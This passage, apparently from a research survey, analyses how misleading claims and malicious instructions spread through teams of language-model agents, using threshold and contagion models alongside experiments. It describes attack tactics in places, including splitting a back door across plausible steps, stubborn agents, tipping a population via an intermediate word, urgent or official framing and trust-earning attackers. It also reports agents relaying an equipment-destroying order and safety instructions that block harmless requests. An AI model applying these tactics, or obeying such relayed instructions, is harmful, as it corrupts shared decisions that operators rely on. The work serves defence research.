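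A small change to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an influence score of 0.13 when its prompt included its own earlier answer alongside a Llama model's, and 0.76 when its own answer was left out. Llama, tested the same way with Qwen as its peer, scored 0.53 in both cases. Requiring agents to record a verdict before they read their peers' verdicts may therefore protect some models but not others.

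Sometimes the peer instead made the agent firmer in its original answer. This happened in 7 to 15 per cent of cases on average, and in more than 40 per cent for some pairs of models. For agents that react this way, the order of messages might affect the outcome, which it does not in bootstrap percolation.

### Safety verdicts and newer models

Deciding whether to install software is somewhat like reviewing content for safety. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models to judge content as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading the verdicts of simulated peers. In one test, up to six peers wrongly called harmless content unsafe. One wrong peer raised the rate at which models dropped a correct verdict by about 12 percentage points, and with six wrong peers the rate reached 96 per cent. Much of the increase came before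 the wrong peers were a majority, so Hu and Qu describe the response as graded rather than as a threshold.

Some models also changed their verdict when all the peers were silent. Mistral-7B and Gemma changed theirs for most of the harmless content, which amounts to accepting a false alarm with m = 0.

When peers contradicted their verdict, the models switched to "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time but to "safe" only 17 per cent. For a back door to be approved, reviewers who had flagged it would have to switch to "safe", so these reviewers would be more likely to block a good version together than to approve a bad one. However, a message from one supposed senior authority made Qwen2.5-7B call harmful content safe in 99 per cent of the cases that it had judged correctly alone. Two of the six models never yielded to such a message.

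Hu and Qu tried the same test on four OpenAI models. The peers made GPT-4o-mini wrongly switch to "unsafe" in 78 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4.1-mini in 8 to 20 per cent. The newest of the four, GPT-5.4-mini, was in between, at 12 to 58 per cent, so newer models are not always harder to sway. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that, among recent open models, the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 per cent for a Llama model.

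*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. The effect was strong when the peers' answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far away, much like the effect of plausibility in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. The paper concludes that a few agents could lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps more easily than many agents could with one large step. An attacker might, for example, split a back door across several harmless-looking updates.

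These experiments measure answers and verdicts. An agent that has to run a command itself may be more careful than one that only has to say "safe", or less careful if it assumes that someone else has already checked.

### Counting peers or reading text

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether language models distinguish different sources from mere repetition. They gave six open models questions from seven datasets, then inserted six lines that stated a wrong answer without naming any speaker. The models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when the prompt only asked them to check again. When the lines were attributed to six numbered people, the figure was 57.4 per cent.

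In a further test on two of the models, one named speaker overturned 51 per cent of correct answers, and six different speakers overturned 63 per cent. The first speaker produced most of the effect, whereas under a fixed k of 2 the first would have no effect and the second would have all of it. A single line with no speaker overturned 92 per cent.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found a clearer effect of numbers. Across 23 models and three datasets, each increase in peer pressure made the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer. More peers therefore tend to have more influence, but the model may be responding to the amount of text that supports an answer rather than the number of independent sources. Operators who want to require two distinct sources need software that identifies and counts them before the language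 model reads anything.

### From a response curve to a value of k

An S-shaped curve becomes an exact threshold if an agent always gives its more probable answer. On the temperature forecasts, Mistral would then have a threshold k of 3 out of ten peers for the plausible claim, 6 for the borderline one and 10 for the implausible one. For a given claim, source and prompt, this is the threshold rule that bootstrap percolation assumes. But the attacker chooses the claim and may influence the source and prompt, so a cautious designer would use the lowest k an attacker could bring about. These experiments also always used ten peers, so they don't show whether an agent that adopts a claim after three endorsements is responding to the number of endorsements or to the 30 per cent share of its peers.

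If agents choose their answers at random according to the curve, their response to a single bad endorsement matters most. Suppose that one such endorsement converts an agent 12 per cent of the time, as in the test with false alarms, and that this also holds for agents with 20 peers each. Each compromised agent would then convert 2.4 others on average, so a single one could start an outbreak, even though agents convert much more often after more endorsements. If the rate for approving something unsafe is lower in the same proportion as the 17 and 75 per cent above, the average drops to about 0.5 and most outbreaks die out quickly. Both numbers are rough, but they show that an operator needs to measure the response to one endorsement precisely, as well as the point where the curve passes one half.

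An average acceptance rate of 12 per cent could also mean two different things. Each agent might have a 12 per cent chance of accepting any bad version, or all the agents might accept the same one in eight bad versions and reject the rest. Laustsen and colleagues found something closer to the second. After reading the peer's answer, all but one of the large models they compared tended to give the same answer to a text in nearly all ten repetitions. A fleet built on one such model could reject seven bad versions in a row and then install the eighth everywhere because a single compromised agent vouched for it.

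## Experiments on cascades through whole networks of agents

Baumann and Starnini measured how a single agent responds to its peers and used that response curve to predict how far a message would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. They then checked the prediction by running those networks with real language models.

### A thousand agents and four political posts

Every agent ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed a post, and stated how many of the agent's peers supported it. The agent then had to say whether it would share the post. Sharing a post here corresponds to accepting an action. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

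The process was bootstrap percolation from a random seed set, except that an agent shared the post with some probability rather than once a fixed number of its peers had shared it. An agent that had not yet shared the post decided again whenever more of its peers did.

Baumann and Starnini used two random networks, with mean degrees of 2 and 5, and a network with hubs, where most agents had three to five peers but the largest hub had 155. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and seed size, with seeds of 2 to 26 per cent of the agents. To measure the response curve, they queried the model 200 times for each combination of d peers and m endorsements, which took about two million queries per post.

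### Neither a fixed number nor a fixed share

Because the number of peers varied, these measurements could distinguish a response to the number of endorsements from a response to the proportion of peers who endorsed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 peers share a post followed them with a probability of at most 0.01, whatever the post. When it saw 20 of 100 peers share a post, the same proportion, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

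Therefore, neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number describes when these agents share a post. The table gives the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share, with the range across the four posts.

| Peers (d) | Share of peers needed | Number of peers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

An agent with 152 peers would still need only six or seven endorsements if the threshold were a fixed number, but almost 50 if it were a fixed share of its peers.

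Agents with few peers responded very differently to different posts. When one of an agent's three peers had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time if it was the post about guns, and between 2 and 23 per cent of the time if it was one of the other three. So the same model with the same prompt can come close to single-exposure contagion for one message and need several endorsements for another.

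### How repeated chances become a hidden threshold

For agents with many peers, the measured probability sometimes fell slightly as more peers shared. The order of updates can then matter, which could have been a problem for the theory. Baumann and Starnini avoid this by looking at all of an agent's decisions together.

Let f(m, d) be the probability that an agent with d peers accepts when it decides at exactly m endorsements. Each new endorsement gives it another chance, so the probability that it has accepted by the time m peers have endorsed is

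$$F(m,d) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[1-f(j,d)\bigr].$$

Suppose an agent with three peers accepts with probability 0.1 at one endorsement, 0.3 at two and 0.6 at three. It refuses all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.25, so it accepts by the third endorsement with probability 0.75. Drawing a threshold for each agent before the run starts would give the same result: 1 for 10 per cent of agents, 2 for 27 per cent, 3 for 38 per cent, and never for the rest. F, the probability of accepting by the m-th endorsement, never falls as m rises, even where f, the probability of accepting at the m-th, does. The process is therefore bootstrap percolation with random thresholds that nobody can see in advance, and the order of updates does not affect the probability of any final outcome.

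This depends on how the simulation handles endorsements that arrive together. If three peers shared a post in the same round, the agent considered one endorsement, then two, then three, and so had three chances to accept. A working agent that checks its messages once an hour and finds three endorsements would probably decide only once. In the example, it would accept with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, so delaying messages could reduce the spread as well as slow it.

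### From one agent to the network

To predict a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini put F into Gleeson and Cahalane's equation for a seed share $\rho_0$, $q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\,G(q)$, where q is again the probability that a link leads to an accepting agent. With the degree shares $p_d$ and the mean degree z as before,

$$G(q)=\sum_d \frac{d\,p_d}{z}\sum_{m=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{d-1-m}F(m,d).$$

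The inner sum averages F over the number of the agent's other peers that may have accepted, and the outer sum averages over agents with different numbers of peers. The equation can be solved by starting with q = 0, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the new q, and repeating until q stops changing. If every agent has three peers and the response from the example, a seed of 5 per cent makes q rise to 5.0, 6.0 and 6.2 per cent, then settle just above 6.2 per cent. A last calculation, which counts all three of an agent's peers, gives a final size of about 7 per cent of the network. With a large enough seed and a steep enough response, q instead keeps rising until most agents have accepted.

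The table lists the predicted tipping seed for each post, meaning the smallest seed from which the cascade reaches half of the agents.

| Post | Random, mean degree 2 | Random, mean degree 5 | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

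The full simulations agreed well with these predictions. On the random network with mean degree 5, the simulated tipping seeds ran from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent, compared with 5.8 to 21.1 per cent in theory. On the network with hubs, they ran from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, slightly above the predicted values. The largest relative gap was for the gun post on the sparsest network, where the agents needed a seed of about 3 per cent instead of the predicted 1.6. Baumann and Starnini attribute the gaps near the tipping points to the small size of the networks, since the theory assumes very large ones. They do not explain why the post about the police spread a little more easily than its measured response implied.

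For three of the posts, more peers made a cascade easier to start, as expected if the number of endorsements an agent needs grows more slowly than its number of peers. The gun post was the exception because many agents with two or three peers shared it after a single endorsement. On the sparsest network, each new sharer led to 0.79 others through such agents, just below the 1 that Watts's condition requires for a single seed to spread, so a small group of seeds was enough to start a cascade.

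### Leaving out the number of peers

An operator might prefer to measure one response curve and apply it to every agent. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging the curves for all the numbers of peers that agents had in a network. Their predictions of the final size were off by an average of 14 percentage points across the twelve combinations of post and network, and by 36 points in the worst case.

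The error was largest on the network with hubs. The average counted each distinct number of peers once, regardless of how many agents had it. Agents with ten or more peers made up only 11 per cent of the network, but they accounted for 94 per cent of the distinct numbers, and so for 94 per cent of the weight in the average. These agents accept at a smaller share, so the average overestimated how easily ordinary agents are convinced. It gave a tipping seed of 1 per cent or less, while the full curves gave 4 to 13 per cent. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of peers reduced the mean error to 9 points.

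The average curve can also underestimate how far a post spreads. For the gun post on the sparsest network, it gave an agent with one sharing peer out of three a 0.45 probability of sharing instead of 0.82, and failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network. No standard correction would fix both the overestimates and the underestimates. The error disappears only when every agent has the same number of peers.

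Measuring the response in one large group is no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response curve measured with 155 peers. Starting from a seed of 0.5 per cent of agents, the post took over every network when they read the curve as a share of peers endorsing it, but hardly spread when they read it as a number of endorsements.

The success of the full prediction was to be expected, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and a count, which were exactly what the measurement covered. Working agents remember earlier exchanges, know who endorsed an action and can read the reasons. The results also come from one small model and one prompt, which encouraged sharing. If the model refused to take a position five times in a row, a coin toss decided for it, which could make an agent that keeps refusing seem willing to share about half the time.

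The seeds were also much larger than a single agent. The smallest had 20 of the 1,000 agents in the full simulations, and five agents in the simulations that replaced the model with its measured probabilities. Under the theory, a cascade from a single randomly chosen seed agent should stall in all twelve combinations, but nobody tested this. The experiment therefore supports a threshold account of cascades that start from groups of compromised agents, provided the thresholds can vary with the message and the number of peers.

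### Group size and the pull of the majority

In a group where every agent sees all the others, a larger group also means more peers. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, started groups of agents with random opinions on a choice between two equivalent options. One agent at a time then saw everyone's current opinion and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. Let x be the share of agents in favour of an option minus the share against it. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the option was close to

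$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1+\tanh(bx)\bigr],$$

a formula that also describes simple magnets. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent with b = 1 joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, and one with b = 3.5 does so about 80 per cent of the time. If b were infinite, every agent would follow a strict majority rule.

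For most models, b fell as the group grew. A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if b is above roughly (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The largest group that could agree was therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These are all old models, and the limit was higher for models with greater general ability. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version published in 2026, reports a limit above 1,000 for the advanced models tested.

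Baumann and Starnini see their result as consistent with this one, but the two effects differ. De Marzo and colleagues found that the curve becomes flatter while its midpoint stays at one half, whereas Baumann and Starnini found that the midpoint itself moves to a smaller share. A flatter curve still helps small minorities. If only 10 per cent of a group favour an option, then under the formula, an agent has a 0.4 per cent chance of joining them when b is 3.5 and 17 per cent when b is 1. De Marzo and colleagues' results support a blurred majority threshold, but agents can cross it in both directions, so acceptance is not permanent.

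Group size also affects which option a group settles on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters and is not told to seek agreement across the group. To simulate large populations with less computation, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to pick each word given each possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Direct runs with the language models gave closely matching results.

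Early luck often decided which word won in small groups, but whenever large groups reached agreement, they settled on the same word. For one pair of words, the chance that GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups to 100 per cent in the largest. The group size at which luck stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

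A test on a team of 20 agents may therefore be weak evidence of how a fleet of 10,000 would behave, even if the agents are identical. The experiment has no compromised agents and does not measure individual thresholds, so it is not evidence for or against a threshold account of compromise.

### Minorities that never give in

A compromised agent can keep endorsing a bad action however many peers object. To model this, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added stubborn agents to groups of 50 that were choosing between opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the earlier formula still fitted nearly every case once they added a bias, h, towards one option:

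$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1+\tanh\bigl(b(x+h)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The bias h shifts the level of support at which an agent is equally likely to choose either option. With h = 0.3, that level is 35 per cent of the group for the favoured option and 65 per cent for the other.

If the majority force is strong enough and the bias weak enough, a group can stay with an option its members would not otherwise choose. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B. In one such pair, on how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents converted the group of 50, and it stayed converted after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The formula also predicted fairly well how large a minority was needed to tip a group. These results support a threshold account. As in Banerjee and Moghaddas's runs, acceptance can last in the group even when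 each agent is free to change its mind.

All 50 agents saw one another, so it made no difference which of them were stubborn. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, played the naming game on networks, using the recorded choices of four models and eleven pairs of words. They started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, then permanently committed some to the other. The critical share was the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

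| Where the committed agents were | Network with hubs | Network with few large differences in degree |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

As in the theory, attackers did the most damage from the hubs. Even there, the median number of agents needed was about 260 out of 10,000, compared with about 1,600 at random positions. Bootstrap percolation would need only about 13 random seeds if each agent had 20 peers and required two endorsements. The naming game looks more like a fractional threshold, under which hubs are hard for randomly placed attackers to convert but dangerous when an attacker controls them.

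For some of the models, denser networks also made a takeover harder. To replace the word that GPT-4o agents favoured, 12.2 per cent of them had to be committed to an alternative when each agent had four peers, and 16.6 per cent when everyone could meet everyone. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 12.8 and 28.8 per cent. But in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, more peers usually made a takeover easier. The difference may arise because an agent in the naming game meets one peer at a time and remembers five encounters, so a hub with 100 peers reacts to the same amount of evidence as an agent with four.

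Baumann and Starnini object that Passaro and colleagues assume an agent's response does not depend on its place in the network. The assumption seems reasonable for this game, since the agents never learn how many peers they have. It would be less safe for agents that can see a list of approvals. The length of memory could also matter. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) argues that agreement depends on memory and network shape together.

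The results also varied widely around the medians. To replace a word that Llama agents favoured, committed agents had to make up roughly a quarter to a third of the population. In the opposite direction, towards the favoured word, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough for six of the nine word pairs that Passaro and colleagues could test, and in other cases the agreement collapsed with no committed agents at all. A single compromised agent may therefore be enough if it promotes something the model already prefers. But in 27 of the combinations they tested, committed agents had to make up 95 per cent or more of the population.

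*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports, by contrast, that changing the network's shape made little difference in its experiments. Making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn mostly prevented agreement instead of winning the others over. This result is compatible with Passaro and colleagues' results, because 10 per cent is below the median critical share for random positions on both of their networks. Populations of four of the eight models also came to believe false claims however the agents were linked, as small shifts accumulated from one exchange to the next. Bootstrap percolation cannot produce this, because nothing spreads in it without a seed.

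### Reaching a difficult target in two steps

An attacker can start by promoting something other than the final target. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical share for every change between eight possible words in large populations of four open models. They combined experiments on the models with equations for the average behaviour of a large population.

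The critical share often depended strongly on the direction of change. Among agents based on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63 per cent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

Because of these differences, an attacker can sometimes use fewer agents by moving the population to an intermediate word first. If changing from A to C takes 40 per cent of the population, but changing from A to B takes 10 per cent and from B to C takes 15, an attacker with 15 per cent can reach C by promoting B and then C. Even using a separate group for each step would take only 25 per cent in total. Flint and colleagues found such cases, including some in which the direct change was impossible, but fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate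 word needed a smaller combined share of the population than the direct change.

A committed group can sometimes succeed without waiting for the population to settle on the intermediate word. In one example with Qwen agents, a direct change took a committed group of 17 per cent, but a group of 14 per cent succeeded by briefly promoting a third word and then switching to its target. If the group switched too early, the original word survived, and if it switched too late, the population settled on the third word. Such an opportunity existed for fewer than one in five changes. Making a third word available could also lower the critical share, even if no one promoted it.

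The experiments support the idea of a critical mass, but its size depends on the two options being compared as well as on the agents. Basic bootstrap percolation has only two states, and a node that changes state never changes back, so the model cannot represent agents moving from one option to another through a third. An operator who finds that agents resist a direct request to disable a security check would still need to test whether they would accept a temporary exception first. However, the words in these experiments were all equally good choices, whereas agents may have strong reasons to reject every step towards a harmful action.

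### Agents that exchange reasons and change back

In most of these experiments, agents saw only votes or words. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents send each other short messages giving a reason for their answer. The researchers ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using four small models, 40 mathematics questions with two possible answers, and 20 political statements. Each agent had its own expertise or personal profile. Prompts labelled messages as coming from friendly or unfriendly peers, and the agents answered again in each of eight rounds.

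To predict an agent's next answer, El and colleagues used a formula like the one for magnets:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_f n_f + w_u n_u + g)}}.$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of friendly peers that currently say yes minus the number that say no, and $n_u$ is the same difference for unfriendly peers. The weights $w_f$ and $w_u$ measure the influence of one peer of each kind, and $g$ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The formula uses the number of peers rather than their share, so it is roughly a soft threshold on a count. Unlike bootstrap percolation, it also counts peers that say no, so an agent with ten friendly peers in favour and ten against gets the same prediction as it would with no friendly peers.

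El and colleagues scored the predictions so that repeating an agent's last answer would be right 50 per cent of the time. On new questions, the formula scored 75 to 86 per cent for the next round. When it predicted all eight rounds from the opening answers alone, it scored 61 to 77 per cent. It did about as well in a mixed community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the pattern is not limited to small or old models. A version that gave friendly and unfriendly peers equal and opposite influence did much worse, and for some models it was close to guessing.

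Some agents later abandoned an answer they had accepted. In most settings, agents in the largest group never changed their answer, but those in the next largest group changed theirs more than twice. Some of this switching could have occurred because all agents answered at the same time, although El and colleagues report similar results when agents answered at different times. In some models, the initial majority weakened or lost its lead in up to about 12 per cent of communities. The results therefore support a response that rises with the number of endorsing peers, but not the assumption that a converted agent stays converted.

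On the mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one, and majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. If the same holds for software, a back door that reviewers can recognise from a colleague's explanation should be harder to spread than one would expect from the number of endorsements. On the political statements, which had no correct answer, opinions moved from left to right more often than from right to left.

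## Experiments with one compromised agent in a working team

When researchers put one compromised agent into teams of language models that solve problems together, it often misled most of the team. It could not have converted any of them if every agent had required two endorsements. But in many of these teams, each agent works from the output of just one other agent, so that rule would also have stopped the normal work.

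### A bad instruction in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an operator for the laboratory robot. After the team had started a normal research task, they sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to destroy equipment. They never chose the manager, which had authority over the other agents, or the operator, which would probably have acted at once without telling the others.

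The experiments covered five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, with 36 runs each. Without a defence, 23 per cent of all runs ended in the harmful action, as did half of the runs with GPT-4o-mini. In one run, the first agent convinced a colleague, the colleague convinced the manager, and the manager gave the order to the operator. Each step took one message from one peer, which corresponds to a bootstrap percolation threshold of k = 1. The agents also reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter that matches the original text would probably miss the later versions.

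Peigné and colleagues compared two defences, a general safety instruction and a false memory in which the agent had refused a different malicious request. Each defence had one version that only encouraged refusal and another that also encouraged the agent to warn its colleagues. To measure whether the defences made agents less willing to help, the researchers sent them unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they carried out.

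| Defence | Runs without the harmful action | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions held back good messages along with bad ones, as a higher endorsement threshold does. Under these instructions, one version of GPT-4o never carried out the attack, but it accepted only 26 or 17 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 92 per cent. The false memories gave similar protection without measurably reducing the acceptance of harmless requests. The instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe. The ranking of the four defences is uncertain because the standard errors are two to three percentage points.

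### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one error in teams built with six common frameworks. They wrote a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. LangGraph and CrewAI used a star, in which a central agent communicates with all the others, and in AutoGen and CAMEL the agents broadcast to one another. The researchers counted an agent as converted if it repeated the notice or relied on it.

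The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. One seed was enough, so k was effectively 1 for this notice. In the chains, k could hardly have been higher, because each agent receives its input from only one predecessor.

In the star-shaped teams, an error that started at the centre infected the whole team in both frameworks. When the error started at an outer agent, the infection rate was only 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. The central agent hears from several workers, and a single worker rarely convinced it, whereas the workers hear mainly from the centre. We would expect this if agents accept a claim only when a certain share of their peers endorse it. But the central agent is also the supervisor, and its authority could explain the difference equally well.

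Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an epidemic model. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent i accepts the error in round t, β the chance that one accepting peer converts it in a round, and δ the chance that it drops the error again. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one peer succeeds, so this model, like that of Sharma and colleagues, assumes k = 1. The fitted value of β was 0.37 for the broadcast teams.

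While few agents have accepted, the error grows if

$$\beta\rho > \delta,$$

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agent reads which. If six agents all read one another, ρ is 5, and βρ is 1.85. The fitted δ for these teams was only 0.025, and it was no higher for any other network shape, so agents almost never dropped the error. The criterion therefore predicts growth in practically any team whose messages can travel in a loop, which makes it of little use for telling safe teams from unsafe ones. It also fails for a strictly one-way chain. There ρ is 0, so the criterion predicts no growth, yet the error can still pass down the chain to every agent. Xie and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

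The model's curves closely followed the observed spread. But both the model and the other fitted formula let a single peer convert an agent, so this fit doesn't show whether k = 1 describes the spread better than a higher threshold would.

In a second experiment, an outside attacker introduced the error. A bare false claim almost always failed to corrupt the team's final result, except in one setting, where it succeeded 47 per cent of the time. When the attacker presented the claim as official or urgent, it succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. Only the framing changed, while the number of sources stayed the same, so the threshold depends on the message, as it did for Banerjee and Moghaddas's single agents.

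### Tracing claims to their source

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that splits every message into single claims before delivery and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim follows from the record, it goes through. If it contradicts the record, the sender gets it back with the evidence and has to rewrite the message. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the fast mode forwards it with a warning, the balanced mode checks it if it comes from an influential agent, and the strict mode always checks it.

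An unconfirmed claim stays unconfirmed no matter how many agents repeat it, which should keep agents from mistaking a relayed approval for a second one.

The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost.

| Defence | Results free of the error | Results free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
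|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control of message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The last two defences stopped the error mostly by keeping the team from doing its work. An operator who looked only at the infection rate would have missed this, as well as the loss of cooperation in the simulated laboratory.

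Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed blocking, only 3 per cent of results were free of the error, compared with 2 per cent without any defence. On LangGraph, the full system's fast mode still let through 42 per cent of the attacks framed as official, and every mode let through 23 per cent of those framed as urgent. The checker relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it may do worse on questions for which nobody has prepared a reliable reference.

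### One agent that never changes its mind

An attacker can also simply keep arguing. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this case with a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how opinions form in groups of people. Each agent has a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and repeatedly averages its starting view, its current view and its peers' views:

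$$y_i(t+1) = \gamma\,y_i(0) + (1-\gamma)\Bigl[\alpha\,y_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t)\Bigr].$$

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting view, α is its reluctance to move from its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that goes to peer j.

Suppose A, B and C are reviewing a new software version. A is compromised and always has confidence 1 that the version is safe. B and C start at 0, with γ = 0 and α = 0.5, and each gives its two peers equal weight. In the first round, B and C both move to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.25. They reach 0.44 in the second round, 0.58 in the third and 0.94 in the tenth. A has persuaded both by repeating itself, which would have had no effect in bootstrap percolation with k = 2.

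If B and C are somewhat attached to their starting views (γ = 0.2), they stop at 0.5 and remain undecided. With no attachment, one agent that never changes its view eventually persuades a connected team of any size, but this can take a long time. In a team of 100 where everyone hears everyone equally and α is 0.5, the others need about 137 rounds to move halfway to its view.

Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker has taken over if its view has more than half of the weight in the team's final average. The conditions depend on how much weight honest agents ultimately give to their peers instead of their own starting view:

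$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

In the example with γ = 0.2, ψ is two thirds. In the table, N is the team size and w is the weight that agents in direct contact with the attacker give it. The last column assumes that agents give all their peers equal weight.

| Attacker's position | Condition for takeover | In a team of six |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | $\psi > \frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}$ | ψ above 0.40 |
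| Any, if all agents are linked | $w > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi)}{N\psi}$ | ψ above 0.77 |
| Edge of a star | $w > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi^2)}{2\psi+(N-2)\psi^2}$ | ψ above 0.87 |

The average includes the attacker, so "takeover" slightly overstates the result. In a fully linked team of six that only just meets the condition, the honest agents have a confidence of 0.4 in the false claim, and most reviewers with that level of confidence would still reject it.

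To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran teams of four to eight agents on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The teams discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. One agent defended a wrong answer for ten rounds, and after each round every agent reported its confidence in each option. The fitted model explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in these reports, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three. Views usually settled within ten rounds, which made those last rounds easier to predict.

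They then measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, on questions that the team got right without an attacker. In teams of six, the rate was 65 per cent with the attacker at the centre of a star, 24 per cent with the attacker at the edge and 33 per cent in fully linked teams.

In a star with the attacker at the centre, each honest agent hears only the attacker. In a fully linked team, it hears the attacker and four honest peers, and the attack succeeds half as often. If one compromised peer were enough to convert an agent (k = 1), the attacker would convert everyone in both cases, and if it took two (k = 2), the attacker would convert nobody in either. A model in which agents weigh the share of their peers on each side fits these results much better than a fixed threshold. Enlarging the team from four to eight generally lowered the success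 rate too, but by less when the attacker was at the centre.

### Trust scores, and attackers who earn them

In this model, a defender can reduce the weight w that others give the attacker. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test each agent on questions with known answers, attach a trust score to its messages, and tell the other agents to follow the scores instead of a simple majority. One version set the scores with ten warm-up questions and then froze them. Another gave every agent the same starting score and updated the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third set the starting scores with the warm-up questions and then kept updating them.

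The table shows the attack's success rate. The patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards.
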